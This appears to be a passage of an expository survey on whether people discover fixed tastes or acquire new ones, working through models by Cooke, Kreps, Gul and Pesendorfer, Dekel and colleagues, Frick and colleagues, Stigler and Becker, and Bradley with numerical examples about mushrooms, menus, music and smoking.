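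In Cooke's own example, a commuter called Alice knows how she feels about the bus but has never taken an Uber. She thinks the bus is probably better. She expects to start walking to a new job tomorrow, so this morning she takes the bus. During the day she learns that she will stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she goes home by Uber. Cooke calls this experimentation. Trying an Uber is more useful to her than it seemed in the morning, because what she learns can now guide several weeks of decisions.

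Alice can learn how much she would like Uber without taking one. If she thinks her tastes for different ride services are correlated, a trip with its competitor Lyft gives her a reason to keep both the bus and Uber open for tomorrow. Similarly, the mushroom sauce isn't on tomorrow's menu, but tasting it helps her learn about a dish that is.

Taste states are harder to bet on than the weather because only one person can observe them. If someone sold the woman insurance against disliking mushrooms, only she would know whether she disliked them, and she would have a reason to lie. Savage's method of finding out what a person believes and wants uses bets on events, so Cooke argues that it can't work on uncertain tastes. He proposes inferring the states from what people choose to consume and which menus they choose for later.

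### The fruits that people never tried

It can be rational to stop trying new things before finding out everything one likes, because trying something new means giving up something else. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude that, for this reason, people will learn their preferences for some goods over time but never learn them for others. One of the three believed for years that she wouldn't like celeriac, until she ate some and found that she did.

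Their argument relies on a minimum portion. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig 2018), which presents an earlier version of the theory, assumes that a person learns her taste for a good only by consuming a meaningful amount of it, called a nibble. Nobody can learn whether they like apples from an atom of apple on the tongue. If they could, they could taste a good while giving up practically nothing, and by Good's theorem they would have no reason to stay ignorant.

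The three economists also ran an experiment in February 2018 with 646 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each subject played a shopping game for 10 or 20 rounds, with 3 or 6 units of money to spend in each. Bread was always available and always worth 65 points per unit. Ten fictional fruits each appeared in a given round with a probability of either 25 or 50 percent. Everything cost 1 per unit.

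The computer drew each fruit's true value for each subject at random from the whole numbers between 50 and 80, and this value never changed. At first the subject saw only a "starting guess", which was the true value plus a random error of up to 25 points in either direction, or up to 49 in half of the treatments. Once she had bought a full unit of a fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value. At the end she got a dollar for every thousand points, which gave her a reason to care about the fruits' values. Subjects earned $4.80 on average, plus 50 cents for a questionnaire.

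Most subjects tried most of the fruits, but only 15.9 percent of those with 10 rounds and 50.2 percent of those with 20 had tried them all by the end. Lack of opportunity explains only part of this, because 85.3 percent of the subjects with 20 rounds had seen every fruit at least once. About 75 percent of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds, although only 57.9 percent had found all the fruits worth more to them than bread. Their choices had become more stable, which an observer could easily have mistaken for a sign that they knew what they liked.

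The fruits that subjects didn't try were mostly the ones the theory predicts. Subjects were less likely to try a fruit if it appeared rarely, had a low starting guess or competed with more valuable fruits, and they tried fewer fruits if they had less money or fewer rounds. Noisier guesses made them more willing to try a fruit that looked bad and less willing to try one that looked good. One result goes against the theory. Subjects with 20 rounds tried a smaller share of the available goods in the first round than subjects with 10, even though the information from an early purchase is worth more to someone with more rounds ahead.

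Delaney and colleagues also found that subjects became too pessimistic. At the start, the errors in their guesses averaged roughly zero. By round 20, the fruits they still hadn't tried were worth about 15 points more than they guessed. A subject who guesses too high buys the fruit and learns its value, but one who guesses too low doesn't buy it and so doesn't correct the guess.

This is a plausible story about celeriac, but it depends on people taking their first impressions at face value. In the noisier treatment, a fruit with a starting guess of 40 is equally likely to have any true value from 50 to 80. Someone who knew that range would expect the fruit to be worth 65, the same as bread, and would have every reason to try it. More generally, the martingale condition implies that a person whose estimates are proper expected values can't predict that they will turn out too low for the things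 she decides not to try. She can still miss out. If a hundred women like the one with the mushrooms all refuse their only plate, about thirty of them would have liked it, even though −0.5 was the right estimate of the plates' average value.

Subjects lost fairly few points because of all this. In the last round, they earned 90.7 percent of the points available to them in the 10-round game and 95.4 percent in the 20-round game. Some of the shortfall also came from plain error. In 21 percent of all their choices, subjects bought something they had already tried when something they knew to be better was on offer. The losses could be larger outside the laboratory, where trying out a job or a house may take a year.

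### Had she always liked them?

The experiment can't show whether real tastes work like this, because the computer fixed the value of every fruit before the first round. The 2018 theory likewise has an axiom that a person's true tastes never change. With real mushrooms, it isn't obvious that she has a taste to discover before she has eaten some.

Hanson thinks the woman either likes mushrooms or doesn't, even before she tastes them at dinner. He said he had always had the potential to like mushrooms, and would have liked them twelve years earlier if someone had put them in his mouth. On this view, liking mushrooms is a disposition, like the solubility of a sugar lump that has never been put in water. The woman can therefore assign a probability to having that disposition, just as she can to rain.

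Callard objected that if a person ever does something, it is trivially true that she had the potential to do it. This is a good objection to the word "potential", but not to the claim about twelve years ago, which could easily be false. Plenty of adults like food that they spat out as children. They always had the potential to like it, in Callard's trivial sense, but they would not have liked it at the time.

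The claim can also be tested, though not on one person, who gets only one first taste. Someone could give a plate of mushrooms to many people who had never eaten them, and give some of them nine more plates. If the proportion who like mushrooms is the same after the tenth plate as after the first, eating them reveals a taste without creating one. If many people dislike the first plate and like the tenth, Hanson's answer is wrong for them, or at least incomplete, because they learned their taste correctly from the first plate and it has since changed.

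The other answer is that tasting made her like them. Perhaps the first five plates are unpleasant and the sixth is good, or she eats her first mushrooms on a happy evening in Paris and would have disliked them in a canteen. It would then be misleading to say that she had liked mushrooms all along. In the table, the value would change from −5 to 10 in the states in which she dislikes mushrooms, and ruling out states can't produce that change.

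One can defend the first answer by putting more into the states. One state could be "dislikes the first five plates and likes every plate from the sixth on", with a separate value for each plate. These values never change, and she finds out which sequence is hers by eating. But one can write down such a state for any history of likes and dislikes, so no history could count as a change of taste. Tasting also becomes much less useful if she might have any of these sequences, because she learns little from the first plate about later ones, whereas with a single fixed taste she could predict even the hundredth.

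If she enjoys a food at the first bite, Hanson's answer is more natural, since there has hardly been time for anything else to happen. For slower cases, it helps to ask about a choice she hasn't made yet. Suppose she has to eat a plate of mushrooms tomorrow. Would eating a single mushroom tonight make tomorrow's plate a better prospect?

If eating mushrooms tonight only informs her, she might learn that she likes them or that she doesn't, but with nothing else on tomorrow's menu she can't act on it. By the martingale condition, tomorrow's plate is worth −0.5 on average whether or not she eats mushrooms tonight. Cooke builds this into his model by requiring that the value of a single-item menu doesn't depend on what the person consumes today. He contrasts his model with one by another economist, Ke, in which today's consumption can directly affect tomorrow's preferences, for instance through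 a liking for variety.

Now suppose she thinks that eating a plate of mushrooms tonight has a 0.5 chance of making her like them if she doesn't already. Eating it would raise the chance that she will like tomorrow's plate from 0.3 to 0.65, and the expected value of tomorrow's plate from −0.5 to 4.75. She would then have a reason to eat mushrooms tonight even though she has no later decision to make about them. She may be wrong about how eating them would affect her, but she can decide whether to eat them tonight without first settling whether she has always liked them.

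## Choosing tomorrow's menu today: what behaviour reveals

A woman who refuses mushrooms in March and orders them in June may have found out that she likes them, or she may have come to like them. Her orders are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them which happened. Economists have tried to learn more by studying the choices people make now about which options they will have later. For example, booking a restaurant commits her to a menu but not to a dish.

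### Fish, steak or both

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank whole sets of options from which they will later pick one. In his model, a menu A is worth the average, over taste states, of the best thing on it. With the probabilities written out, this is

V(A) = Σ P(s) × max v(b, s),

where the sum runs over the states s and the maximum over the dishes b on the menu. Suppose a woman is booking a table for tomorrow and thinks two taste states are equally likely. In one, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4. In the other, fish is worth 3 and steak 8.

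| Menu | Best value if she wants fish | Best value if she wants steak | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Steak only | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 8 | 9 |

She would pick a fish restaurant over a steakhouse, but she would rather go somewhere that serves both. Having both is worth 2.5 more to her than fish alone because she can find out what she wants before she orders. The same calculation gave the value of tasting the mushroom sauce.

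If a diner already knew what she would want tomorrow, a menu with two dishes would be as good for her as one with only her favourite. So if she goes out of her way to get the longer menu, an observer can infer, without asking her, that she is unsure of her later tastes.

Kreps derived the taste states rather than assuming them. He assumed that adding options never makes a menu worse, and that if chicken adds nothing to a menu of fish, it also adds nothing to a menu of fish and steak. From little more than this, he proved that a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible later tastes in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, call it surprising that such weak assumptions are enough.

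### Leaving the cake off the menu

Now suppose a woman tonight rates salad at 10 and cake at 2 for tomorrow's dinner, but expects that tomorrow she will want the cake and eat it. By tonight's values, a menu with both is worth only 2, because she expects to eat the cake. A menu with only salad is worth 10, so she prefers it. Kreps's assumptions rule out this preference, because under them adding an option never makes a menu worse.

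Unlike the woman with the fish and the steak, she foresees an appetite tomorrow that she doesn't endorse, which gives her a reason to bind her later self. The other woman endorses whichever appetite she turns out to have, so tonight she already values steak at 8 if she will want it tomorrow.

It would be natural to conclude that the second woman expects her values to change. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offered another explanation, in which they stay the same and the cake merely tempts her. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, write u(x) for how good a dish is when it is the only one on the menu, and v(x) for how tempting it is. A menu is then worth

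U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

with both maxima taken over the dishes on it. She eats the dish with the highest u + v. If this isn't the most tempting dish, she also pays a cost of self-control, equal to the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one she eats.

Let u be 10 for salad and 2 for cake, as before, and let v be 0 for salad and 5 for cake. With both on the menu, u + v is 10 for salad and 7 for cake, so she eats the salad. But the menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5 to her, because she has to resist the cake. If we raise the cake's v to 12, its u + v rises to 14 and she gives in. The menu is then worth 14 − 12 = 2, the same as cake alone.

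Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that when temptation always wins, the woman ranks menus just as she would if she foresaw a change of taste, as in the model Robert Strotz proposed in 1955, where a person's later preferences differ from her earlier ones. They think the two accounts differ in what would be good for her. On their account, she has the same preferences at dinner as the night before, so removing the cake makes her unambiguously better off. On Strotz's, she wants the cake at dinner by the values she has then, and loses something if it isn't there.

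A woman who thinks her taste is likely but not certain to change can rank the menu with both dishes strictly between salad alone and cake alone, even though that ranking looks like better evidence of self-control. Suppose she gives herself a 5/8 chance of wanting the cake tomorrow and eating it. By tonight's values, the menu with both is worth 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5, the same as for the woman who resists. To tell the two women apart, one would have to watch them at dinner, where the woman who resists always eats salad and the other eats cake on five nights out of eight.

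Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, claim that in finite settings their model covers all the behaviour that the changing-preferences approach generates. If they are right, an observer in such a setting can always describe a person as tempted when her preferences have in fact changed. This suits a theorist who wants to assume fixed preferences, but it also means that the person's behaviour is no evidence that her preferences are fixed.

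Their model excludes some people, because it assumes that combining two menus always gives a menu ranked between them or level with one of them. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who fears craving sugar on some days and salt on others. One menu has a healthy snack and a sweet one, and another has the same healthy snack and a salty one. Each menu exposes her to only one of the cravings, but the combined menu exposes her to both, so she may rank it below either. Gul and Pesendorfer say that they left out such elaborate kinds of temptation to stay close to the standard model. People also choose short menus for reasons unrelated to appetite, for example because a long one may be harder to think about.

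### Tossing a coin for dinner

Kreps's theorem gives a list of possible later tastes, but not a unique one. Dekel and colleagues show this with a person who cares only about how many options she has. The possible options are fish, steak and pasta. Here are two lists of three taste states that both produce her ranking. In each, a menu's value is found by taking the value of its best option in each state and adding the three together.

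| Dish | First list: states 1, 2, 3 | Second list: states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

On the first list, a single dish is worth 4, any two are worth 5, and all three are worth 6. On the second, the totals are 3, 5 and 6. Both lists fit everything she does, because both value a menu more when it has more dishes. But on the first list she will have one favourite and be indifferent between the other two dishes, while on the second she will never be indifferent between any two.

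Dekel and colleagues tell the two lists apart by adding lotteries to the menu. One such dish is "steak or pasta", for which the waiter tosses a coin. A menu with fish and this dish is worth 5 on the first list and 4.5 on the second. Adding "fish or steak", also decided by a coin, is useless on the first list, because in every state she likes one of the existing options at least as much. On the second list it raises the menu's value to 5, because in state 2 it is worth 1.5 and the other dishes are worth 1 each. A person who would go to even slight trouble to get the extra dish therefore cannot have the values on the first list.

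They prove that this works in general, given two main conditions. The person must expect her later tastes to obey expected-utility theory, so that she values a coin toss between two dishes at the average of their values. She must also not care tonight whether she will be allowed to toss coins among the dishes on the menu. If the set of later tastes is finite, her ranking of menus then reveals which tastes are in it, which of them make her want more options, and which make her want fewer. Under a stronger independence condition, the same taste can't do both. An observer could therefore tell that the woman with the salad foresees a taste for cake and wants protection from it, but not whether that taste was a temptation or a change.

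Nobody has seen a menu of this kind, and Dekel and colleagues concede that coin tosses over food are artificial. They reply that ordering a dish is already something of a lottery over spices, temperature and texture. This is fair, but the observer needs to know how a person ranks a vast number of such menus, and a diner's choices reveal only a few of those rankings.

The three economists were mainly interested in people who can't list everything that might happen. Such a person may know that her description of the world is incomplete without knowing what is missing. She can still rank menus, and if she meets the conditions, she will act as if she had a complete list of how she might feel about the dishes. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether she really foresees these feelings or whether the list is only the theorist's summary of her choices.

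### Likely or important

Even with the coin tosses, her choices don't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. Suppose a dish is worth nothing to someone who isn't in the mood for it. Anna thinks she is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow, and values fish at 2 if she wants fish and steak at 4 if she wants steak. Beth thinks the chances are 1/3 for fish and 2/3 for steak, and values whichever dish she wants at 3.

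For Anna, having fish on the menu contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1 and having steak contributes 1/2 × 4 = 2. For Beth, the contributions are 1/3 × 3 = 1 and 2/3 × 3 = 2. Anna and Beth assign the same value to every menu, including those with coin tosses, because only the product of probability and value affects the total. Kreps's own formula adds up the best values without probabilities and can represent the same preferences.

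The picnic example had the same problem once the value of a consequence could depend on the weather. The problem is harder to avoid here since, as Dekel and colleagues point out, a person values flexibility only because her preferences vary with the state, and Savage's method of finding probabilities requires preferences that stay the same in every state.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives another example, adapted from the letters between Savage and Aumann. A paralysed man's wife privately thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within the year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. Her willingness to bet on his recovery therefore combines how likely she thinks it is with how much the money would then be worth to her. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but said he was "willing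 to live with it until something better comes along".

Tsakas proposes having the wife bet on something else. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he got, so her bets on that question do reveal her beliefs. Say she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30 percent. Her bets will then show that she puts the chance of a placebo at 25 percent if he recovers and 56.25 percent if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to 50 percent, so she must put his overall chance of recovery at 20 percent. The chance that he both takes the placebo and recovers is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.50 chance of a placebo gives his chance of recovery without the drug as 10 percent, which is her original belief.

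This method requires somebody to check whether the husband has recovered before settling the bets. Only Anna knows whether she wants fish, so economists have looked for other ways to separate probability from value when the uncertainty is about tastes.

Dekel and colleagues suggest using money, assuming it is worth the same to a person whatever she feels like eating. Consider a menu with steak and "fish with a refund", where the refund is worth 3.5. When Beth wants steak, she will still take the fish with the refund, because steak is worth only 3 to her. Anna will take the steak, which is worth 4 to her. They now value the menu differently, so an observer can tell them apart. This partly restores Savage's assumption, for money instead of food, and it would fail for the wife in Tsakas's example.

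An observer can also use information about the outside world to tell Anna and Beth apart. Sadowski's *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009) allows choices among menus to depend on exogenous states, interpreted as information. In the model of *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), these states affect how likely each taste is, but not how much an option is worth to someone who has that taste. Suppose a cold evening makes steak more appealing and halves the contribution of fish for both women, from 1 to 0.5. Anna's chance of wanting fish must have fallen from 1/2 to 1/4, so steak now contributes 3/4 × 4 = 3. Beth's chance must have fallen from 1/3 to 1/6, so steak now contributes 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. This difference identifies which woman is which if the observer knows how often evenings are cold and cold weather doesn't also make a wanted steak taste better.

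The most direct remedy is to also observe what Anna and Beth order. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with how often she later picks each option. If Anna orders fish on half of her evenings and Beth on a third, these frequencies give the missing probabilities, and the menu rankings then determine the values. Ahn and Sarver prove that only one set of probabilities and values fits both kinds of data, up to trivial rescaling.

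Their result requires that each woman correctly foresees her own tastes, and they give two conditions for checking this. The first is that if adding a dish makes a menu more attractive to her, she must sometimes order it. A woman who pays extra for a restaurant with fish and never orders it breaks this condition. The second is that if she sometimes orders a dish, other than to break a tie, adding it must have made the menu more attractive. A woman who sees no point in having fish on the menu but then orders it breaks this condition, because she has a taste she didn't foresee.

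These conditions test which tastes she foresees, but not how likely she thinks they are. Suppose Anna orders fish on only a third of her evenings but still believes the chance is a half. Her menu rankings are consistent with either probability, so the observer will wrongly assign her both Beth's probabilities and Beth's values.

### A mood looks like a discovery

The woman who booked a table with fish and steak on the menu could have been in either of two situations. She may never have eaten the restaurant's fish or steak, and the waiter will bring samples before she orders. She will then learn which she likes, and she expects to go on liking it. Or she may already know both dishes well and be equally likely to be in the mood for either, in which case she won't learn a lasting taste before she orders. In both situations, a menu with only fish is worth 6.5 to her, one with only steak is worth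 6, and one with both is worth 9, so she values flexibility equally.

*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, published in *Econometrica*, develops a model of the second kind, in which taste shocks are transient given the state of the world. A person who saves money because she can't predict what she will want to spend it on has the same reason to keep her options open as someone who is still finding out what she likes. Anyone has this reason if she is unsure of her later tastes and endorses whichever ones she turns out to have.

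The effect of her mood can also be described as learning, because tomorrow she will learn what she feels like eating. If the model's states include her appetite on each date, none of her per-state values has to change. But what she feels like eating tomorrow is a different fact from the one the samples reveal, and it will be out of date by the weekend. We can't tell from a single booking which of the two facts she was waiting to learn.

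### Following the same people

An observer can't tell from one dinner whether someone has discovered what she likes or is just in a certain mood, but may be able to tell from several. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) study an observer who sees what a large population chooses in each period and what the same people chose before. Each person knows her own current tastes and picks what she likes best, so her choices look random only to the observer. The economists first allow tastes to evolve in any way, then ask what choices would look like if people were instead learning about a fixed taste.

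A learner's current liking for a dish is her best estimate of how much she really likes it. By the martingale condition, her possible estimates tomorrow must average to her estimate today. Suppose she chooses fish tonight because she expects to like it more than steak, by 1 unit. More experience may move that difference up or down, but it can't be certain to turn negative, since negative numbers don't average to 1. So if a large group of learners choose fish tonight and face the same choice tomorrow, some of them must choose fish again. If everyone in a group switched to steak, their tastes would have to be changing, or at least they would not be learning in this way.

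Frick and colleagues call this pattern consumption inertia, and show that in simple settings, where today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, it characterizes people with a fixed but unknown taste. They distinguish it from consumption persistence, in which people who chose fish before are more likely to choose it now than people who chose steak. Persistence characterizes tastes that may change but tend to last. The two patterns occur together in their illustrative brand-choice figures, so finding persistence doesn't rule out learning.

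With only two dishes, counting repeat orders is a weak test, because half of the people who have fish tonight will have it again tomorrow even if everyone's mood is equally likely to go either way each night. It would help to know how strongly people prefer what they choose. Suppose that everyone in one group is in the mood for fish tonight and values it at 10 and steak at 4, and that money is again worth the same to them in every mood. Tonight they would pay 6 more for fish. Tomorrow half of them will again pay 6 more for fish and the other half will pay 5 more for steak, so on average they will pay only 0.5 more for fish. If they were learners with accurate beliefs, the average would still be 6, however much each person's valuations had changed. When today's choices affect tomorrow's options, Frick and colleagues use a more formal condition that reflects the same averaging property.

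They also identify behaviour that no exogenous process of changing tastes can explain. Suppose the restaurant adds pasta tonight, and everyone who orders it would otherwise have had steak. The people who order fish are then the same people who would have ordered it without the pasta, so their choices tomorrow should also be the same. If they aren't, seeing pasta on the menu must have affected them, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect.

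All this assumes that tastes evolve independently of what people choose. The observer learns something about a woman from her order, but eating the dish doesn't change her later tastes. Frick and colleagues say that their results extend to habits, but the basic model leaves out the possibility that eating mushrooms makes her like them, which mattered most in the mushroom example. If people who ate mushrooms last week order them more often this week, they may have acquired the taste by eating them, or they may have liked mushrooms already.

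A lottery can separate these explanations. Frick and colleagues use one for a related problem about schools. In their example, 30 percent of parents at one school choose a private after-school centre, against 20 percent at another, even though the first school also offers a cheap programme of its own. The extra option seems to have made the centre more popular, which would be odd, but different kinds of parents may have picked the two schools. If the first school admits applicants by lottery, one can look at those who lost, who are the same kind of parents as those who got in but face the other school's options. One could likewise let people apply for a plate of mushrooms, serve it to a random half of them, and see what all of them order next week. Since chance decided who got a plate, a difference between the two halves would show that eating mushrooms affected later orders. It could still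 have done so by informing people, so one would also have to check whether their liking for mushrooms rose on average or only spread out.

In *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, Duraj (2018) adds beliefs about the outside world and lets the observer see outcomes as well as choices. Suppose an employer hires applicants from one group more often than from another. He may think the second group is less likely to do the job well, or he may get less satisfaction from their success. His hiring rates alone don't show which. If the observer also sees that both groups succeed half the time, a belief that one is worse must be mistaken. Duraj gives conditions under which varied enough choices reveal whether the employer has a false belief, a preference for one group, or both.

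Duraj's other example is a student who is learning which careers she would like while also revising her beliefs about which ones she could get. At some point she stops learning about her taste, but grades and internships keep changing her beliefs about her prospects. Someone who saw only that she had dropped a finance course couldn't tell whether she had learned that she disliked finance or that she was unlikely to get a job in it. Duraj argues that an observer with a longer record can tell when her taste has settled, and can compare how fast two students learn theirs. As in the work of Frick and colleagues, learning a fixed taste and having an evolving one look identical in data from a single period.

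In both models, choices reveal tastes without influencing them. Pramanik's August 2026 preprint, *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, drops this assumption. An observer infers the distribution of preferences from people's public choices, and this inferred distribution then affects what people want. In Pramanik's example, investors choose between a safe asset and a risky one, and their trades change perceived market sentiment, which changes their appetite for risk. Pramanik claims to prove that when this feedback shows up in behaviour, no dynamic random utility model can fit the data. If the proof holds, some patterns of choice would rule out both learning about a fixed taste and any taste that evolves on its own.

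The investors' values need not have changed. In the example, an investor's "preference state" can include expected returns and private information about the market as well as her attitude to risk. If she sees others buying the risky asset and concludes that they know something, she has learned a fact and wants the asset for the same reasons as before. Showing that her values changed would require evidence that the others' trades altered how much risk she would accept at given odds, and the trading record doesn't show what odds she had in mind.

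## The music lover and the smoker: explaining changed tastes by fixed ones

An investor who buys more of a risky asset may have changed only her view of its returns. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to explain nearly all apparent changes of taste in a similar way, by a change in something other than taste. The Latin maxim means that there is no disputing about tastes, and people usually take it to mean that argument has to stop once it reaches them. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that nobody argues about tastes, just as nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

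Stigler and Becker's case for fixed tastes is mostly about method. An economist who explains new behaviour by a new taste has to stop there and leave the rest to psychologists, while one who assumes fixed tastes has to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and may find one. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove the thesis directly. Instead, they take four kinds of behaviour that seem to require changing tastes (addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion) and try to explain each without a change in tastes.

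### An hour of music

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall thought of this as a change in the man, whereas Stigler and Becker think the man has become better at listening.

They start from the idea that people don't want market goods or hours for their own sake. A household uses them, along with its skills, to produce the things it does want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. The music lover wants "music appreciation", M, and other commodities, Z. Her utility function U(M, Z) never changes. She produces appreciation from the time t that she spends on music and her stock of musical skill S, so that

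M = M(t, S).

The music lover produces more appreciation when she spends more time on music, and she gets more from each hour as her skill grows. Her skill comes partly from education and partly from the appreciation she has produced in the past. Stigler and Becker call this skill "music capital" because she builds it up now and uses it later.

Suppose the music lover's appreciation is her skill times her hours of listening, M = S × t, and that M units in a week are worth 4√M to her. Each hour of listening displaces other activities worth 1 to her. An hour yields one unit of appreciation in her first year and two by her second.

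| | Skill | Hours a week | Appreciation | Its value | Value minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second year | 2 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The hours in the table are the best choice for her in each year. Her taste for music is the same in both years, since the formula 4√M has not changed, although her friends see her listening to twice as much music and conclude that she has come to like it more. Sixteen units of appreciation would have been worth 16 to her in the first year too, but would have taken sixteen hours. The time she needs for each unit has since fallen from an hour to half an hour. Stigler and Becker call this time a shadow price, because she gives it up to get the unit even though no shop charges her for it.

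If she foresees this, she has a reason to listen more in the first year. Suppose each weekly hour in the first year adds 0.05 to her skill in the second. With skill S, the most she can gain in the second year, net of the cost of her time, is 4S, so an extra hour now is worth 0.2 to her later. This lowers the net cost of an hour now from 1 to 0.8, and she listens for 6.25 hours a week instead of 4. Stigler and Becker derive the general version, in which the shadow price of appreciation is the cost of the time it takes now minus the value of the time it will save later. That saving shrinks towards zero as a person nears the end of her life, so Stigler and Becker expect people to build up musical skill mainly when they are young, and perhaps to let it decline when they are old.

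Her hours need not rise. If doubling her skill had led her to want 6 units of appreciation instead of 4, she would have needed only three hours a week to produce them. Her hours rise only if her demand for appreciation is elastic, which here means that she more than doubles the amount when its price halves.

### A cigarette that does less

Stigler and Becker explain harmful addiction by reversing the effect of past consumption. Listening to music builds up a stock that makes later listening more effective, but using heroin to produce "euphoria" runs the stock down, so each later dose is less effective. They also list smoking among the addictions, and the same reasoning applies to a woman who smokes because it calms her.

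Suppose that a smoker who gets C units of calm a day values one more unit at 16/C², and that a cigarette costs her 1. At first each cigarette gives one unit of calm, so she smokes four a day, where another unit would be worth 16/16 = 1, the same as its cost. Some years later each cigarette gives only a quarter of a unit, so a unit of calm costs 4. She now stops at two units, where another would be worth 16/4 = 4, and those two units take eight cigarettes. She smokes twice as much as before and gets half as much calm, though her taste for calm has not changed.

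According to Stigler and Becker, addicts use more and more because their demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with. This reverses the common explanation that addicts respond little to price because they are addicted. Somebody who readily gave up euphoria as it became more expensive would use less heroin over time. The smoker's demand for calm is inelastic because she cut her consumption of it only by half when its price quadrupled.

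They draw a prediction about taxes from this. If the cost of a cigarette rises by 20 percent, the woman in the example smokes about 9 percent less. If the cost of an hour of music rises by 20 percent, the music lover listens about 31 percent less. So a tax on a harmfully addictive good mainly takes money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one mainly reduces how much they consume. Stigler and Becker suggest using the elasticity to tell whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial. This does test one explanation against another, but both assume fixed tastes.

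"Harmful" here means only that using the drug lowers the stock. A person who foresees the damage has a reason to use less when young, or never to start. Stigler and Becker conclude that if she foresees it accurately and uses heroin anyway, preventing her would make her worse off. That conclusion follows from the model, but it is hard to believe of many actual heroin users, and it depends mostly on the assumption that she foresees the damage accurately.

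### Advertisements, old habits and new coats

Stigler and Becker explain even advertising without a change in tastes, by treating it as one more input to household production. A woman who buys jewellery wants prestige, and an advertisement persuades her that a certain necklace will bring her more of it. The prestige then seems cheaper, so she buys the necklace. They say that her new belief may be false. Her tastes have stayed the same, but if the necklace impresses nobody, it would be odd to say that she has learned anything.

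They explain habit by the time and effort that decisions take. Searching for the best price every time one buys bread takes more effort than the savings are worth, so people search occasionally and otherwise go back to the same shop. They use the same reasoning to explain why the old cling to customs that the young abandon. An older person has spent decades acquiring knowledge suited to the old ways and has few years left to benefit from new knowledge. She could have the same preferences as her granddaughter and still change less. This account competes with Hanson's explanation of changing cultural values, which relies on a constant wish for respect, and it needs no claim about people's underlying desires.

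Fashion is harder to explain with fixed tastes, because a coat can go out of style without becoming less warm or more expensive. Stigler and Becker suggest that the buyer wants social distinction, which is scarce. When other people dress better, her distinction falls, and she has to buy something new to get it back. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) later described past experience and other people's influence as two stocks, personal capital and social capital, on which a person's choices depend.

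Karni and David Schmeidler pursued the same idea in 1990 in *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes*, a model of fashion in which people care about who else is using a product. Such preferences can produce a cycle. Suppose there are two social classes and two colours of coat. The upper class wants to look different from the lower class, which wants to look like the upper class. Everyone starts in blue. The upper class switches to red, the lower class follows, the upper class goes back to blue, and the lower class follows again. Each person's ranking of "a blue coat when the others wear red" against "a red coat when the others wear red" stays the same throughout, but a shopkeeper who recorded only the colours would think that the taste for blue had died out and then revived.

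The picnic example used the same approach with the pavilion. A blue coat no longer seems to change in value once the description of the consequences includes who else is wearing one.

### Three ways to revise a preference

The philosopher Richard Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines the claim that we have a general framework for explaining behaviour if we assume that people maximize expected utility and that their tastes are fixed and the same for everyone. He compares three models, each of which lets more things change than the last.

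In classical conditioning, only the person's information changes. Her fundamental desires stay fixed, and so do her fundamental beliefs, which include how likely she thinks one thing is given another. This is enough to explain why the woman who hears a forecast of rain cancels her picnic, and why the one who enjoys a mushroom sauce then accepts the plate.

Jeffrey conditioning also lets her prior beliefs change, while her fundamental desires stay fixed. Suppose the woman with the picnic wakes up and puts the chance of rain at 60 percent instead of 40, without having heard anything she could point to. The expected value of the picnic falls from 2 to −2. She hasn't ruled out any state, and she still values a wet picnic at −10 and a dry one at 10.

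Generalized conditioning lets desires change as well, so it can represent the woman who hears no forecast but comes to enjoy the rain. One enters the new value for "wet picnic", keeps the values for "dry picnic" and "staying at home", and calculates the rest. Neither of the other models can represent her change unless one finds a belief that has changed.

Even here, when one enters a value for a proposition, the differences in value between the more specific possibilities within it stay the same. If an umbrella used to add 3 to the value of a wet picnic, it still adds 3. But a woman who has come to enjoy rain probably cares less about her umbrella. To represent that, one has to enter separate values for wet picnics with and without an umbrella. One can use the model to work out how a change in some values affects others, but only if one already knows which values changed first.

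It also doesn't explain why the change began. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as the mechanical result of adding information to fixed desires. In *Preference change and conservatism* (2013), Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and leaves out an important mechanism of change. He compares it with the approach of Sven Ove Hansson, who asks how to revise a preference ordering so that it stays consistent after some preferences have changed.

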